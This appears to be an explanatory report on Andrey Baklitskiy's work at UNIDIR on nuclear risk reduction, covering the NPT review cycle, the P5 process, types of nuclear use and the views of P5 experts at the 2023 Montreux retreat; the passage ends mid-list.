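# Andrey Baklitskiy's work at UNIDIR on nuclear risk reduction and emerging technologies

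## Baklitskiy, UNIDIR and the forums where nuclear risk is discussed

Andrey Baklitskiy is a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, where he works on nuclear arms control and nuclear risk reduction. Risk reduction measures, such as a hotline between two capitals or advance notice of a missile test, are intended to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely while the weapons still exist.

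Baklitskiy's main publication at UNIDIR is about how experts from the P5 see the risk of nuclear use and what they think could reduce it. The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five of the nine nuclear-armed states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The risk of nuclear use became a more pressing subject after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of a nuclear danger "not seen since the height of the Cold War".

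### Career

Baklitskiy earned a degree in regional studies at Ural Federal University in Russia and then worked at the PIR Center, a Moscow think-tank that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation. According to his European Leadership Network profile, he directed its information programme and its programme on Russia and nuclear non-proliferation, and edited its monthly bulletin, *Yaderny Kontrol* ("Nuclear Control"). Some of his work before UNIDIR was on the Middle East, including a PIR Center paper he edited on a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction and a Valdai Club paper he co-wrote on what the Iranian nuclear deal meant for cooperation between Russia and the United States. He also attended NPT meetings in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

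Baklitskiy held research posts at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy and its university, MGIMO. According to Global Governance Forum's *Andrey Baklitskiy*, he worked at MGIMO's Center for Advanced American Studies. He taught courses on non-proliferation and emerging technologies at both institutions, according to a PIR Center biography. In 2019–2020 he was a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think-tank in Washington.

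Baklitskiy is a member of the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts who draft proposals for reducing nuclear arsenals. He has also taken part in "track 2" groups on US–Russian strategic relations. Track 2 talks are held among people who hold no government office, many of them former officials. He has sat on the PIR Center's advisory board since 2024, according to the PIR Center's *Baklitskiy, Andrey A*.

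It is less clear when he joined UNIDIR, as his staff profile there gives no start date. His Global Governance Forum profile places him at MGIMO after his CSIS fellowship ended, and a UNIDIR seminar programme of 5 December 2023 lists him as a senior researcher. He must therefore have moved to Geneva between 2020 and the end of 2023.

### What UNIDIR is

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, set up by the General Assembly in 1980. Its researchers do not speak for the UN Secretariat or any member state. Its funding comes mainly from voluntary contributions by governments, with a smaller subvention from the UN budget. In a report to the General Assembly, the institute's trustees said it urgently needed a larger subvention to keep its research sustainable (United Nations, 2024). The institute is small. UNIDIR's *Roundup Outlook 2024* (2024) reports 66 full-time personnel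 and 148 events with more than 11,000 participants. Baklitskiy works in the programme on weapons of mass destruction. Other programmes include conventional arms, space security, and security and technology.

UNIDIR can offer people from rival states a private place to talk, which a foreign ministry cannot. An official who talks about nuclear doctrine commits a government, and the other side will treat any hint of flexibility as the opening position in the next negotiation. Retired officials and academics can try out an idea and then drop it. UNIDIR, as a UN body, also belongs to no alliance, so Moscow and Beijing probably find its invitations easier to accept than a Western ministry's. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, all non-nuclear-weapon states, supported the project behind Baklitskiy's main report (Baklitskiy and Opatowski, 2024, *Nuclear Risks*). Three of the four are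 now in NATO, so the project's funding is less neutral than UNIDIR itself.

Private discussions among experts matter more when governments are not holding official talks. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that a lack of strategic dialogue among the major nuclear-armed states continued to impede arms control in 2025. At the end of that year, it saw little sign of negotiations involving China, Russia and the United States in any format. But the experts whom UNIDIR convenes cannot bind anyone, so whatever they agree on still has to reach a government that wants it.

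### The NPT and its review cycle

Most of the official discussion of nuclear risk happens in and around the NPT, which has been in force since 1970. Under the treaty, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear facilities. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all members, including the P5, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline, and the states that renounced nuclear weapons have long complained that disarmament is too slow.

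Only a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan could therefore join only by disarming, and they have stayed out. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. As a result, four nuclear-armed states do not take part in discussions at NPT meetings.

Members review the treaty roughly every five years. A Preparatory Committee meets in each of the three years before a Review Conference. The conference tries to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single state can block it. Objections blocked the document in both 2015 and 2022. Before the next conference, in New York in spring 2026, Marcelo Câmara warned that a third failure could badly damage the treaty's relevance in the eyes of much of the world. He was giving Brazil's view at a meeting summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *ONN–Diplomatic Academy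 Vienna Dialogue*.

Risk reduction became more prominent during this cycle. Groups of states had been promoting it for some years, among them the Stockholm Initiative, which submitted a package of proposals in 2021. Members submitted two working papers on it to the first preparatory session in 2023, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, also discussed it. The idea meets some suspicion, since states waiting for disarmament may see it as a way for the P5 to appear active while keeping their weapons. UNIDIR's organisers addressed this concern in *Nuclear risk reduction at the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), their announcement of a panel on the topic, writing that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament but can reinforce commitments that states have already made. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, similarly makes removing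 the danger of nuclear war the immediate goal and disarmament the final one.

### The P5 process

The five nuclear-weapon states also consult regularly among themselves on their duties under the NPT. These consultations, known as the P5 process, began in London in 2009. They have included talks on doctrine and produced a joint working paper on "strategic risk reduction" in December 2021 and a glossary of nuclear terms, whose second edition appeared in 2022.

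The five great powers need a shared glossary. The Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence", *weishe*, can also cover coercion, so an American and a Chinese official may use the "same" term for different policies. The experts UNIDIR gathered in 2023 still saw differences over what "deterrence", "nuclear posture" and "strategic stability" include. Some wanted the five to continue the glossary and develop it further.

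The best-known P5 text is the five leaders' joint statement of 3 January 2022 on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in Geneva in 1985. They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war, and that none of the five aimed its weapons at another state. The statement did not provide for inspections or set a timetable. Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight weeks later, but diplomats and experts still cite the text because all five states have already committed to it. Participants in the UNIDIR retreat thought that spelling out such existing commitments and checking that states carry them out would be a good place to start.

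PIR Center's *Reinforcing the guardrails against catastrophe and advancing nuclear disarmament diplomacy* (2025) is harsher on the five, charging that they have failed to hold constructive talks on disarmament and risk reduction for more than a decade while spending tens of billions of dollars a year on modernising their arsenals. The glossary and the January 2022 statement both fall within that decade, so the charge holds only if "constructive" means leading to limits on weapons, and by that test it seems fair.

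### His work at UNIDIR

Baklitskiy's confirmed work at the institute makes a short list:

- 31 August to 2 September 2023. UNIDIR held a retreat in Montreux, Switzerland, for experts from the P5. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risks* (2023), the notice of the event, names no organiser; Baklitskiy's documented part is the report that he later co-wrote. The notice puts the number of experts at eighteen and the report at 14, with no explanation of the gap.
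- 5 December 2023. He moderated a closed online seminar for experts from non-nuclear-weapon states. The programme, UNIDIR's *Mapping Global Nuclear Perceptions* (2023), put three questions to them: which nuclear risks seem most pressing in each region, how those perceptions have changed, and what could be done.
- 23 January 2025. UNIDIR released the retreat report, which carries the date 2024. His co-author was Sarah Ruth Opatowski, then a research assistant at the institute.
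- 18 November 2025. UNIDIR published his commentary *Dynamite makes a poor building material* (2025), on Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*.
- 10 December 2025. The programme for UNIDIR's *Nuclear arms control at crossroads* (2025), an online discussion, lists him as moderator. The panel was Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START treaty, Anton Khlopkov of the Center for Energy and Security Studies and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment.
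- 24 February 2026. He was the announced moderator of a panel in Geneva on risk reduction and the NPT, with the British, Chinese and Austrian ambassadors among the speakers.
- 6 May 2026. He was the listed moderator of UNIDIR's *Ensuring sustainable progress for nuclear risk reduction* (2026), a side event at the Review Conference in New York. British and Chinese officials were again on the panel.

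Neither of the 2026 panels had an official from France, Russia or the United States.

In *The threat of tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, Baklitskiy explains why nuclear use in Ukraine is a risk and why he considers "tactical nuclear weapons" a misnomer. The item is undated and comes from Wilton Park, the British government's conference centre.

Baklitskiy's colleagues did much of UNIDIR's other nuclear work. In UNIDIR's *Nuclear weapons*, a running list of its publications on the subject, the retreat report is the only entry with his name between August 2023 and June 2026. Opatowski alone wrote the 2026 compendium that sorts official risk reduction proposals into eight categories, and Tim Caughley wrote the 2025 report on the dangers of arms races. Bidgood and Revill (2026) thank Baklitskiy for comments on a draft of *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*. The list also has no report on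 the December 2023 seminar, so only the views of the nuclear-weapon states' experts are on record at length.

### Reported views and his own

The Montreux retreat ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Baklitskiy and Opatowski therefore credit opinions to "one expert", to "some participants" or to the experts of one country. Some views had more support than others. Participants "broadly agreed" that the political deadlock limits what risk reduction can achieve, while one person proposed banning space-based weapons for attacking targets on land.

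The country chapters need particular care. Each draws only on experts from that country, who described their government's thinking but did not speak for it. With 14 experts from five countries, the average is fewer than three per country, so "the Chinese perspective" or "the French perspective" may rest on two or three people. The experts were senior, and some were former officials, so their accounts are useful, but they are still second-hand evidence of what a government believes.

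None of this is Baklitskiy's own opinion, although his name is on the cover and a standard UN notice makes the authors solely responsible for the views expressed. He and Opatowski give their own views mainly in the introduction, where they argue that states can do little about nuclear risk while disagreeing on what it is and where it comes from. They also chose what to keep and rearranged the discussion within each chapter.

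They also updated the text in places. For example, it calls Sweden a NATO member, though Sweden joined in March 2024, six months after the retreat. Readers cannot always tell a remark made in Montreux from a later addition, but most of the discussion reflects the situation in September 2023.

Baklitskiy's November 2025 commentary is a short piece about a film, written in the first person. UNIDIR prefaces it with a notice that it reflects the author's views and not necessarily the institute's. He argues that nuclear deterrence is a way of managing a danger that people have built for themselves, and that it can fail even when everyone does their job. Of the dated items from his time at UNIDIR, this commentary is the fullest statement of his own position. His work as a moderator reveals much less about what he thinks, since a moderator's role is to put questions to the panel.

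## What counts as a nuclear risk

At its simplest, nuclear risk is the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon. Governments and experts agree on little beyond that, and Baklitskiy and Opatowski give five reasons why.

Nuclear risk depends on context. A missile test that draws little attention in a quiet year can, during a war, look like preparation for an attack. The causes of risk also reinforce one another. For instance, distrust makes arms control harder, and the loss of arms control adds to the distrust.

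Deterrence depends on some risk, because a nuclear threat restrains an opponent only if the opponent sees some chance that it will be carried out. So when a government that relies on deterrence talks about reducing nuclear risk, it usually means reducing one particular risk, or reducing risk to a level it finds acceptable.

Risk assessment is also subjective. Leaders weigh the danger of using nuclear weapons against the danger of holding back, which might mean suffering a first strike, fighting a ruinous conventional war or losing the state. A leader who expects one of these may see nuclear use as the less risky choice. Finally, nobody can know the whole range of risks, because states keep their nuclear programmes secret and are deliberately vague about when they would use the weapons, and because complex systems fail in ways nobody predicted.

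Some participants in Montreux suggested that states should accept that several definitions exist. That is probably the only workable approach for now, but it allows two governments to support "risk reduction" while wanting opposite things. In a volume he edited (UNIDIR, 2020), Wilfred Wan gives the examples of no-first-use pledges and taking nuclear forces off high alert. Proposals for both have stalled. Some states think these steps would lower the risk, while others think they would raise it by undermining strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first.

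### Four types of nuclear use

Participants at the retreat used a list of four types of nuclear use that Wan had drawn up at UNIDIR in 2019. He sorted them by how use could come about, because that determines the remedy; better locks on warheads, for example, don't address the risk from a vague doctrine.

Doctrinal use is the use of nuclear weapons under a state's declared policy, usually in retaliation. The simplest example is a nuclear response to a nuclear attack, but declared policies often cover non-nuclear attacks too. Russia's 2014 military doctrine, which Wan cites, allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a term it did not clearly define. In a crisis, a leader would have to decide whether an attack met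 such a condition.

Escalatory use brings nuclear weapons into a crisis or war already under way. It almost happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the US Navy used depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The Americans did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. One captain told an officer to ready his submarine's nuclear torpedo. By some accounts he could not reach Moscow, and he decided against firing only after consulting his officers.

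Unauthorised use means use by people with no authority to order it, such as rogue officers or terrorists with a stolen or home-made device. This has never happened, but during the Soviet coup of August 1991 the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the outside world for about three days, and civilian leaders lost control of the nuclear arsenal. Loyal officers reportedly disabled his nuclear briefcase.

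Accidental use results from technical or human error. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no time to check the system and reported a false alarm on instinct. He was right, because a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches. In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack had entered the live warning system at the North American air defence command. The report reached the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who learned that it was false just before he was due to call the president.

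The types overlap, as Wan acknowledges. If the submarine captain had fired, that would have been escalatory use, and also unauthorised use if he needed an order from Moscow, which is still disputed. If Petrov had passed on the alarm and Soviet leaders had launched in response, the cause would have been an error, but the launch would have followed doctrine, as retaliation for an attack they believed was real. A leader who launches on a false alarm acts both deliberately and by mistake, and because of such overlaps Wan finds the older division between deliberate and inadvertent use inadequate.

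A crisis makes all four types more likely because forces go on alert, leaders have less time to think and local commanders may gain more freedom to act. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) adds that growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities may open new routes to nuclear use, which governments have not studied thoroughly.

### Why inadvertent escalation gets most of the attention

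Diplomacy concentrates on inadvertent escalation, a kind of escalatory use in which misperception or miscalculation turns a crisis or war into nuclear use that no side intended at the start. The P5 discuss it among themselves, and so do several wider groups, including the Stockholm Initiative. Baklitskiy and Opatowski list four reasons why it gets so much attention.

Reducing inadvertent escalation fits how the nuclear-weapon states already see the world, and no progress is possible without their agreement. It could also make deterrence safer without requiring states to give it up. They can explain a particular exercise or missile launch while staying vague about when they would use nuclear weapons. They can also keep what the economist Thomas Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately lets a confrontation become dangerous so that its opponent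 backs down first. That tactic works only if escalation could get out of control, so states that rely on it have a reason to reduce inadvertent escalation but not to eliminate it.

The other two reasons are more practical. One is that the collapse of arms control treaties affects inadvertent escalation more directly than other types of risk. This reason has become stronger since the retreat. New START, which limited Russian and US deployed strategic warheads and delivery vehicles, expired in February 2026, and Guterres called the risk of nuclear use "the highest in decades", according to GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse*.

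States already have tools for reducing nuclear risk, such as hotlines, military-to-military contacts and advance notifications. They can use these without settling their wider disputes or limiting their weapons, but Baklitskiy and Opatowski concede that even these modest measures have been hard to separate from politics.

The first two reasons suggest that the topic is popular because it requires little of the nuclear-armed states. The P5 process supports this. According to the UNIDIR volume, the five states concentrated on nuclear use arising from "misunderstandings and misjudgments" and focused less on deliberate battlefield use or technical accidents. Misunderstandings are comfortable for them to discuss because the term implies that no state's policy is at fault.

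But self-interest does not fully explain the focus on inadvertent escalation, since the Stockholm Initiative consists of non-nuclear-weapon states, which have no deterrent of their own to protect. The danger is also real, as the submarine incident shows, and a working hotline would help after an accident or an unauthorised launch too. Ambiguity is also a source of misperception, so a serious effort against inadvertent escalation would eventually require clearer doctrines. The focus is therefore a reasonable place to start. Its main weakness is that it offers little protection against a leader who understands the situation and decides to use nuclear weapons anyway.

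### The renewed fear of intentional use

Participants in Montreux worried about that kind of leader. They said that, for the first time in a long while, fear of intentional nuclear use had grown alongside the older fear of inadvertent use. Some thought leaders might see nuclear weapons as practical tools of war, or use deterrence as cover for aggression. Some also suspected that certain nuclear-weapon states had become willing to accept more nuclear risk in return for gains in national security.

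In *A dynamite film, but a house of cards on nuclear reality*, Thomas Wright recalls serving on the US National Security Council in October 2022, when American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 percent if Russia's forces in Ukraine faced collapse. Those forces did not collapse, so the estimate was never tested.

In *What We Learned From Recent Calls for a Russian Nuclear Attack*, published in July 2023, Baklitskiy examined a proposal by Sergei Karaganov, a prominent Russian foreign policy expert, to frighten the West by threatening nuclear strikes and to carry them out if necessary. Most other Russian experts rejected the idea. Baklitskiy objected that Karaganov never explained what Russia would hit, when it would strike or why the West would then back down. He argued that a strike might not achieve Russia's goals and that the risk of escalation and a nuclear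 response would be very high.

Baklitskiy was less sure what would count as the "exceptional circumstances" in which a state might resort to nuclear weapons. Most people in the West did not believe that Moscow would consider military defeat in Ukraine exceptional enough. They could point to Kherson, which Russia abandoned in 2022 soon after Vladimir Putin had annexed the region and promised to defend Russian territory by "any means". Baklitskiy thought that, as far as anyone could judge, Karaganov had not persuaded the Russian leadership, but he warned that this guaranteed nothing because one person would make the decision. Hotlines and notifications would do little to reduce that risk.

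### "Tactical" nuclear weapons

Any Russian nuclear use in Ukraine would probably involve what most people call a tactical nuclear weapon, a term Baklitskiy considers a misnomer. Wilton Park's one-line summary of this view omits his reasons, but others have argued the case at more length.

There is no internationally agreed definition of tactical nuclear weapons, partly because no treaty has ever covered them, according to IRSEM's *The Return of Tactical Nuclear Weapons*. They are supposed to have a shorter range and a smaller yield than strategic weapons, and to be meant for the battlefield. Russian usage defines them by range, typically up to 500 km, according to RUSI's *Russia's Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons and Its Views of Limited Nuclear War*. Yield does not clearly separate the two categories, because some Russian submarine-launched missiles that count as strategic can carry low-yield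 warheads. Pavel Podvig, a colleague of Baklitskiy's at UNIDIR, told Novaya Gazeta Europe for *All guns blazing* (2024) that there is "no clear line" between them.

The other argument is about consequences. James Mattis, then US defence secretary, told Congress in 2018 that any nuclear weapon used at any time would be "a strategic game changer", Scientific American reports. Baklitskiy's warning about escalation after a Russian strike supports this argument.

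Modern War Institute's *Would Russia Use a Tactical Nuclear Weapon in Ukraine* calls the claim that no nuclear weapon is tactical "simply wrong" and more emotional than rational. NDU Press (2025) warns that planners who overestimate a single detonation, expecting it to wipe out whole units or cities, may overreact and widen the war.

A small warhead can have a limited effect on a battlefield and still transform the war politically. Baklitskiy is right to object to the word "tactical", because it describes the battlefield effect and obscures the political one. But it would be a mistake to conclude that every nuclear strike must lead to all-out war, since a government that believed this would have little reason to hold back after the first one.

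### "Dynamite makes a poor building material"

Baklitskiy gives his broader view of deterrence in his UNIDIR commentary on the film *A House of Dynamite*, in which a single nuclear missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago. American interceptors fail to stop it, and the president has about 18 minutes to decide how to respond.

He agrees with critics of the plot that a lone missile attack on the United States is implausible and that the military would probably fire four or more interceptors instead of two. But a few more incoming missiles with modern countermeasures would probably produce the same result. He also accepts that the president would be under no immediate military pressure to retaliate, since American command and control would still be intact. The pressure would be political and psychological, because advisers would warn that restraint looked weak and invited further attacks.

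His main argument then runs as follows:

1. Deterrence seems intuitive and reliable until it fails. In the film everyone is prepared and follows procedure, and the missile comes anyway.
2. After it fails, every option is catastrophic. Doing everything right does not guarantee survival.
3. Nobody designed the system as a whole. The builders of the first atomic bomb did not have deterrence in mind, and no one in 1945 foresaw nine nuclear-armed states or missiles that cross oceans in minutes. People fitted the strategy to the weapons later.
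4. Deterrence is therefore a way of managing a danger that people created, and states are now planning to add to that danger.

The argument is persuasive about what happens after deterrence fails. It does not show how likely failure is, or whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. Baklitskiy mentions the view that the dynamite is worth having because it deters others, but does not answer it.

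Michael Rühle, a former NATO official, defends deterrence in *Eight Decades after Hiroshima, Why Nuclear Deterrence Prevails Over Nuclear Abolition*. He accepts that it is risky and that 80 years without nuclear use do not prove it fail-safe, but considers it necessary until someone finds a better way to prevent major war. He notes that both world wars broke out before nuclear weapons existed. In *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity*, Kallenborn (2024) adds that people would still know how to build nuclear weapons after abolition, and that if the great powers then went to war, they would race to rearm without the secure forces and crisis communications that make today's arsenals less unstable.

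This is a strong reply to anyone who wants rapid abolition, but Baklitskiy does not call for that, and Kallenborn himself supports smaller arsenals and risk reduction, so they differ mainly in emphasis. The underlying question is whether preventing other wars through deterrence justifies the yearly risk of nuclear war, and history cannot settle it. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one, compared with about 92% if the yearly chance were 0.1%. Eighty years without nuclear war is consistent with both figures, although the first would be alarming and the second might be tolerable.

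Other defenders, Bradley Bowman and David Adesnik, argue in Real Clear Defense's *Learning the Right Lessons From 'A House of Dynamite'* (2025) that the film supports the case for better missile defences and a modernised arsenal, since Russia, China and North Korea are not disarming. Wright argues that the United States would almost certainly identify the attacker within hours, days or weeks, and that its missile submarines would survive, so the president could wait until after the impact to retaliate. The military point is right, and Baklitskiy had already conceded it, but it is much harder to know whether a president would wait while a missile fell on Chicago.

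### The film as a test of the four types

The film's attack is also hard to classify using Wan's list. Neither he nor Baklitskiy classifies it, so the classification here is this report's own.

The launch could belong to several types, depending on facts the president does not have. It was unauthorised if a submarine commander acted alone, and accidental if a system malfunctioned. If a government ordered it outside a crisis, it fits the list poorly, because it did not result from escalation and most declared doctrines are about retaliation.

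American retaliation against the country responsible would be doctrinal use. But if the president struck every likely adversary before the missile landed, most of the countries hit would be innocent and would see the attack as an American first strike. Any of them with nuclear weapons could then retaliate under its own doctrine. So an accident could turn into a deliberate nuclear war within an hour, with each government believing that it was only responding.

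Wan's types are therefore more useful for preventing nuclear use than for responding to it. A government can try to prevent each type separately, with safer warheads, tighter control over who can fire them and clearer doctrines. Once a missile is in the air, the right response depends on which type of use it is, and the government may not be able to determine that in 18 minutes.

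## What experts from the five nuclear powers fear and what they would accept

A president with 18 minutes to respond and no proof of who fired would rely on existing beliefs about the country's rivals. UNIDIR held its Montreux retreat to learn what those beliefs are in each of the five nuclear powers and whether they allow for agreement.

### How the retreat worked

There were 14 experts according to the report and 18 according to UNIDIR's notice. A few gave prepared talks before each general discussion. Experts from each country described how their government thinks about nuclear risk, and the group then discussed what each state might offer the others.

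Besides being anonymous and unofficial, the accounts date from 2023, when Joe Biden was US president and New START was still formally in force.

### Five accounts of nuclear risk

The table condenses the national accounts that Baklitskiy and Opatowski recorded, together with some positions that experts took in the later discussions.

| Experts from | Main fears | What they wanted or rejected |
|---|---|---|
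| United Kingdom | Doctrines from different regions interacting; governments departing from their declared doctrine | Doubted that a no-first-use policy is credible |
| Russia | A combined nuclear and conventional strike on its nuclear forces; a limited nuclear exchange getting out of control | Arms control that also covers conventional weapons; attention to each side's "core interests" |
| France | Eroding norms; nuclear threats used for coercion | Talks on doctrine, launch notifications and binding security assurances; rejected "sole purpose" |
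| China | Escalation between nuclear powers; US modernisation; US policy on Taiwan | Clearer US doctrine and targeting policy; patience over demands for proof |
| United States | Rivals doubting its resolve and trying a limited strike | More non-nuclear options; one expert suggested ruling out disarming strikes |

The British and French experts worried mostly about the nuclear order as a whole, while the American, Russian and Chinese experts named specific actions by their rivals. This is probably because Britain and France have small arsenals and depend on larger powers following the rules.

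British participants feared that a decision in a South Asian crisis might change the calculations in a European one, or the reverse. They said Britain trusts a state's doctrine more when the state's exercises and actions are consistent with it. Britain is deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons. Each new prime minister writes secret "letters of last resort", with instructions in case an enemy nuclear strike destroys the government.

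The Russian experts' first concern was a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at destroying an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. They thought arms control treaties had made a purely nuclear strike of this kind much less feasible, but that conventional missiles could now be used against some of the targets. A few Russian analysts with more radical views had imagined an attack on silos and command centres using only conventional weapons. The experts acknowledged that this fear is dangerous because it could lead a state to adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before anything lands. Under that policy, a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 could start a war.

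French participants described Russia's nuclear rhetoric over Ukraine as "risk manipulation", the use of nuclear threats to coerce others. Some experts pointed out that Moscow had not changed the operational status of its nuclear forces, and thought this restraint might be a basis for new norms. The Americans were more sceptical about relying on norms that adversaries routinely violate, although they fully supported the norm against using nuclear weapons.

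Chinese experts described a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. They said that US modernisation seemed to be making China's arsenal obsolete, so China felt pressure to modernise too, and its secrecy then made that modernisation look more threatening to the West. One Chinese expert doubted that the United States would endanger itself for Taiwan, even by giving conventional help. American experts feared that Beijing might act on this belief and trigger the American response it had ruled out.

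American experts worried less about a massive nuclear attack than about a rival using a few weapons to make the United States back down. Russian experts feared that a single "signalling" strike could lead to all-out war, and participants noted Chinese concern about a limited American first strike. France openly keeps the option of a "final warning", a single non-strategic, air-launched nuclear strike that its president could order if France's vital interests were threatened. The strike would be meant to stop a war, but its success would depend on the other side reading it correctly, and British and French experts doubted that nuclear signals are easy to read.

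### Preventing first use or managing escalation

These fears lead to different ideas about what the P5 should discuss. China and Russia generally prefer to focus on preventing the first use of a nuclear weapon, while the United States and NATO tend to focus on managing escalation at every stage, including after one has been used.

Each approach has a reasonable argument behind it. The Russian experts said few rules would remain after a first nuclear strike, so nobody could predict what would follow. If so, plans to keep a nuclear war limited may give leaders false confidence about starting one. The opposing argument is that a rival may strike first whatever it has promised, and might be tempted to if the other government could only surrender or launch an all-out retaliation.

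China's official position matches what the experts described. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, quotes the argument in a 2023 Chinese working paper that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management". China has also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and wants the five powers to make that pledge to one another. Russia is less consistent, since it prefers to discuss preventing first use but its doctrine allows first use.

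In Montreux, the argument began with a suggestion that the United States show more interest in ideas its rivals favour, such as no first use. Participants thought the Americans might find the subject easier to discuss in terms of "sole purpose" or how to make a no-first-use pledge credible. A sole-purpose declaration usually means that a state keeps nuclear weapons only to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. Some governments treat it as equivalent to no first use.

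A French expert objected that "sole purpose" would harm French strategy and might even increase nuclear risk. The expert probably objected largely because France might deliver its final warning before anyone else had used a nuclear weapon. Allies that rely on American protection against a large conventional attack may also feel less secure if Washington rules out a nuclear response to one.

The British experts doubted China's pledge for another reason, suggesting that Beijing might not be able to keep it if circumstances changed. Participants therefore proposed that China publish a paper describing the policy and the measures that support it. In writing it, Chinese officials could consider how their forces and exercises would differ without the pledge. This is a good test because rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that changes nothing about a state's forces. One Chinese expert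 asked the others, especially the Americans, to be patient about demanding such a demonstration.

An American expert then suggested that China and Russia seemed to fear a massive counterforce strike more than first use as such. The United States could therefore rule out disarming strikes against both countries and declare that it would use nuclear weapons only to protect its own survival and that of its treaty allies. Washington would keep the option of using them first to save an ally.

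A Russian expert replied that the group first needed to establish what removing the threat of counterforce would mean. The objection was substantial because a president's promise not to target silos would leave the missiles able to destroy them, and a promise about nuclear weapons would not address Russia's fear of conventional counterforce strikes. A serious offer would have to limit certain weapons or where they are deployed, which would amount to arms control.

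Any new declaration would also meet deep suspicion. Participants thought that even if the United States changed its doctrine, it would struggle to convince China. Chinese experts had in the past wrongly believed that the United States had a conventional intercontinental missile programme and planned to put nuclear warheads on its hypersonic weapons. Some participants suggested exchanging data to ease the fear of a disarming strike. Others answered that such an attack would need preparations too large to hide.

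The participants did not settle the dispute, but the American proposal was probably the most promising one they discussed, since it addressed what the other side said it feared. A no-first-use policy would require the United States to weaken a promise to its allies and still would not protect Russia from conventional missiles.

### The measures they discussed

Most of the general proposals were familiar. Participants wanted the P5 to resume regular contacts between their armed forces, discuss doctrine, limit offensive forces and be more open about arsenals and exercises. They also wanted to revive lapsed or damaged agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies. One expert thought that better political relations would reduce risk more than any of these measures, and that for Russia and the West this meant ending the war in Ukraine.

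Other proposals were more specific:

- NATO and Russia could open an informal channel to clear up Russian misperceptions about the Baltic Sea region.
- Nuclear powers could refrain from nuclear exercises and tests of nuclear systems during a conventional war.
- China could publish a ten-year plan with caps on its weapons, subject to a major change of circumstances.
- China could keep its nuclear and conventional launch sites physically apart, so that an attack on one would be less likely to look like an attack on the other.
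- States could stop using test launches of strategic missiles to send political messages.

Many of the suggestions were for concessions by another country. An American proposed the Chinese ten-year plan, and a Chinese expert asked Washington to clarify its targeting. Limits would also be hard to negotiate. One Chinese expert thought China should enlarge its arsenal until it considered its threat convincing, while an American said further talks with Russia on reducing weapons would be difficult while China's forces appeared unconstrained. If both governments took these positions, each would wait for the other before accepting limits.

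Participants therefore recommended starting with "easier" topics that each state would be comfortable discussing. They suggested technical talks among the firefighters who protect nuclear sites, since the United States and Russia had useful discussions on this after wildfires approached their weapons laboratories almost two decades earlier. The five might also affirm that only a president or prime minister should have the highest authority over nuclear use. China and Russia could brief the others on their own communication links. Some participants wondered whether a new label, such as "prevention of nuclear war", would attract states that dislike the term "risk reduction".

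They chose a poor example when they suggested that nuclear power plants in war zones might be easier to discuss than the security of stored warheads. Russia had already blocked the outcome of the 2022 Review Conference over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Even a technically simple topic can involve a dispute over who controls territory. The firefighting talks look more promising because they raise no such dispute.

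### What non-nuclear-weapon states want

The retreat left out the countries that would suffer from a nuclear war without having any say in it. At a seminar in December 2023, UNIDIR asked experts from those countries about regional risks, changing perceptions and possible remedies. The opening speakers came from George Mason University in the United States, the University of the Western Cape in South Africa, the European Leadership Network and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. UNIDIR has not published their answers.

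Opatowski's compendium partly fills the gap, though it covers governments and not independent experts. UNIDIR's *Nuclear weapons risk reduction* (2026) dates its publication to 22 April 2026, days before that year's Review Conference opened. It draws on more than 100 official documents, with proposals made between the 2015 Review Conference and the 2024 preparatory session. Opatowski sorts the proposals into eight categories:

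1. arms control and disarmament
2. multilateral agreements and commitments
3. crisis prevention and management
4. transparency and confidence-building
5. doctrine and declarations
6. operational measures
7. governance of technology
8. outreach and research

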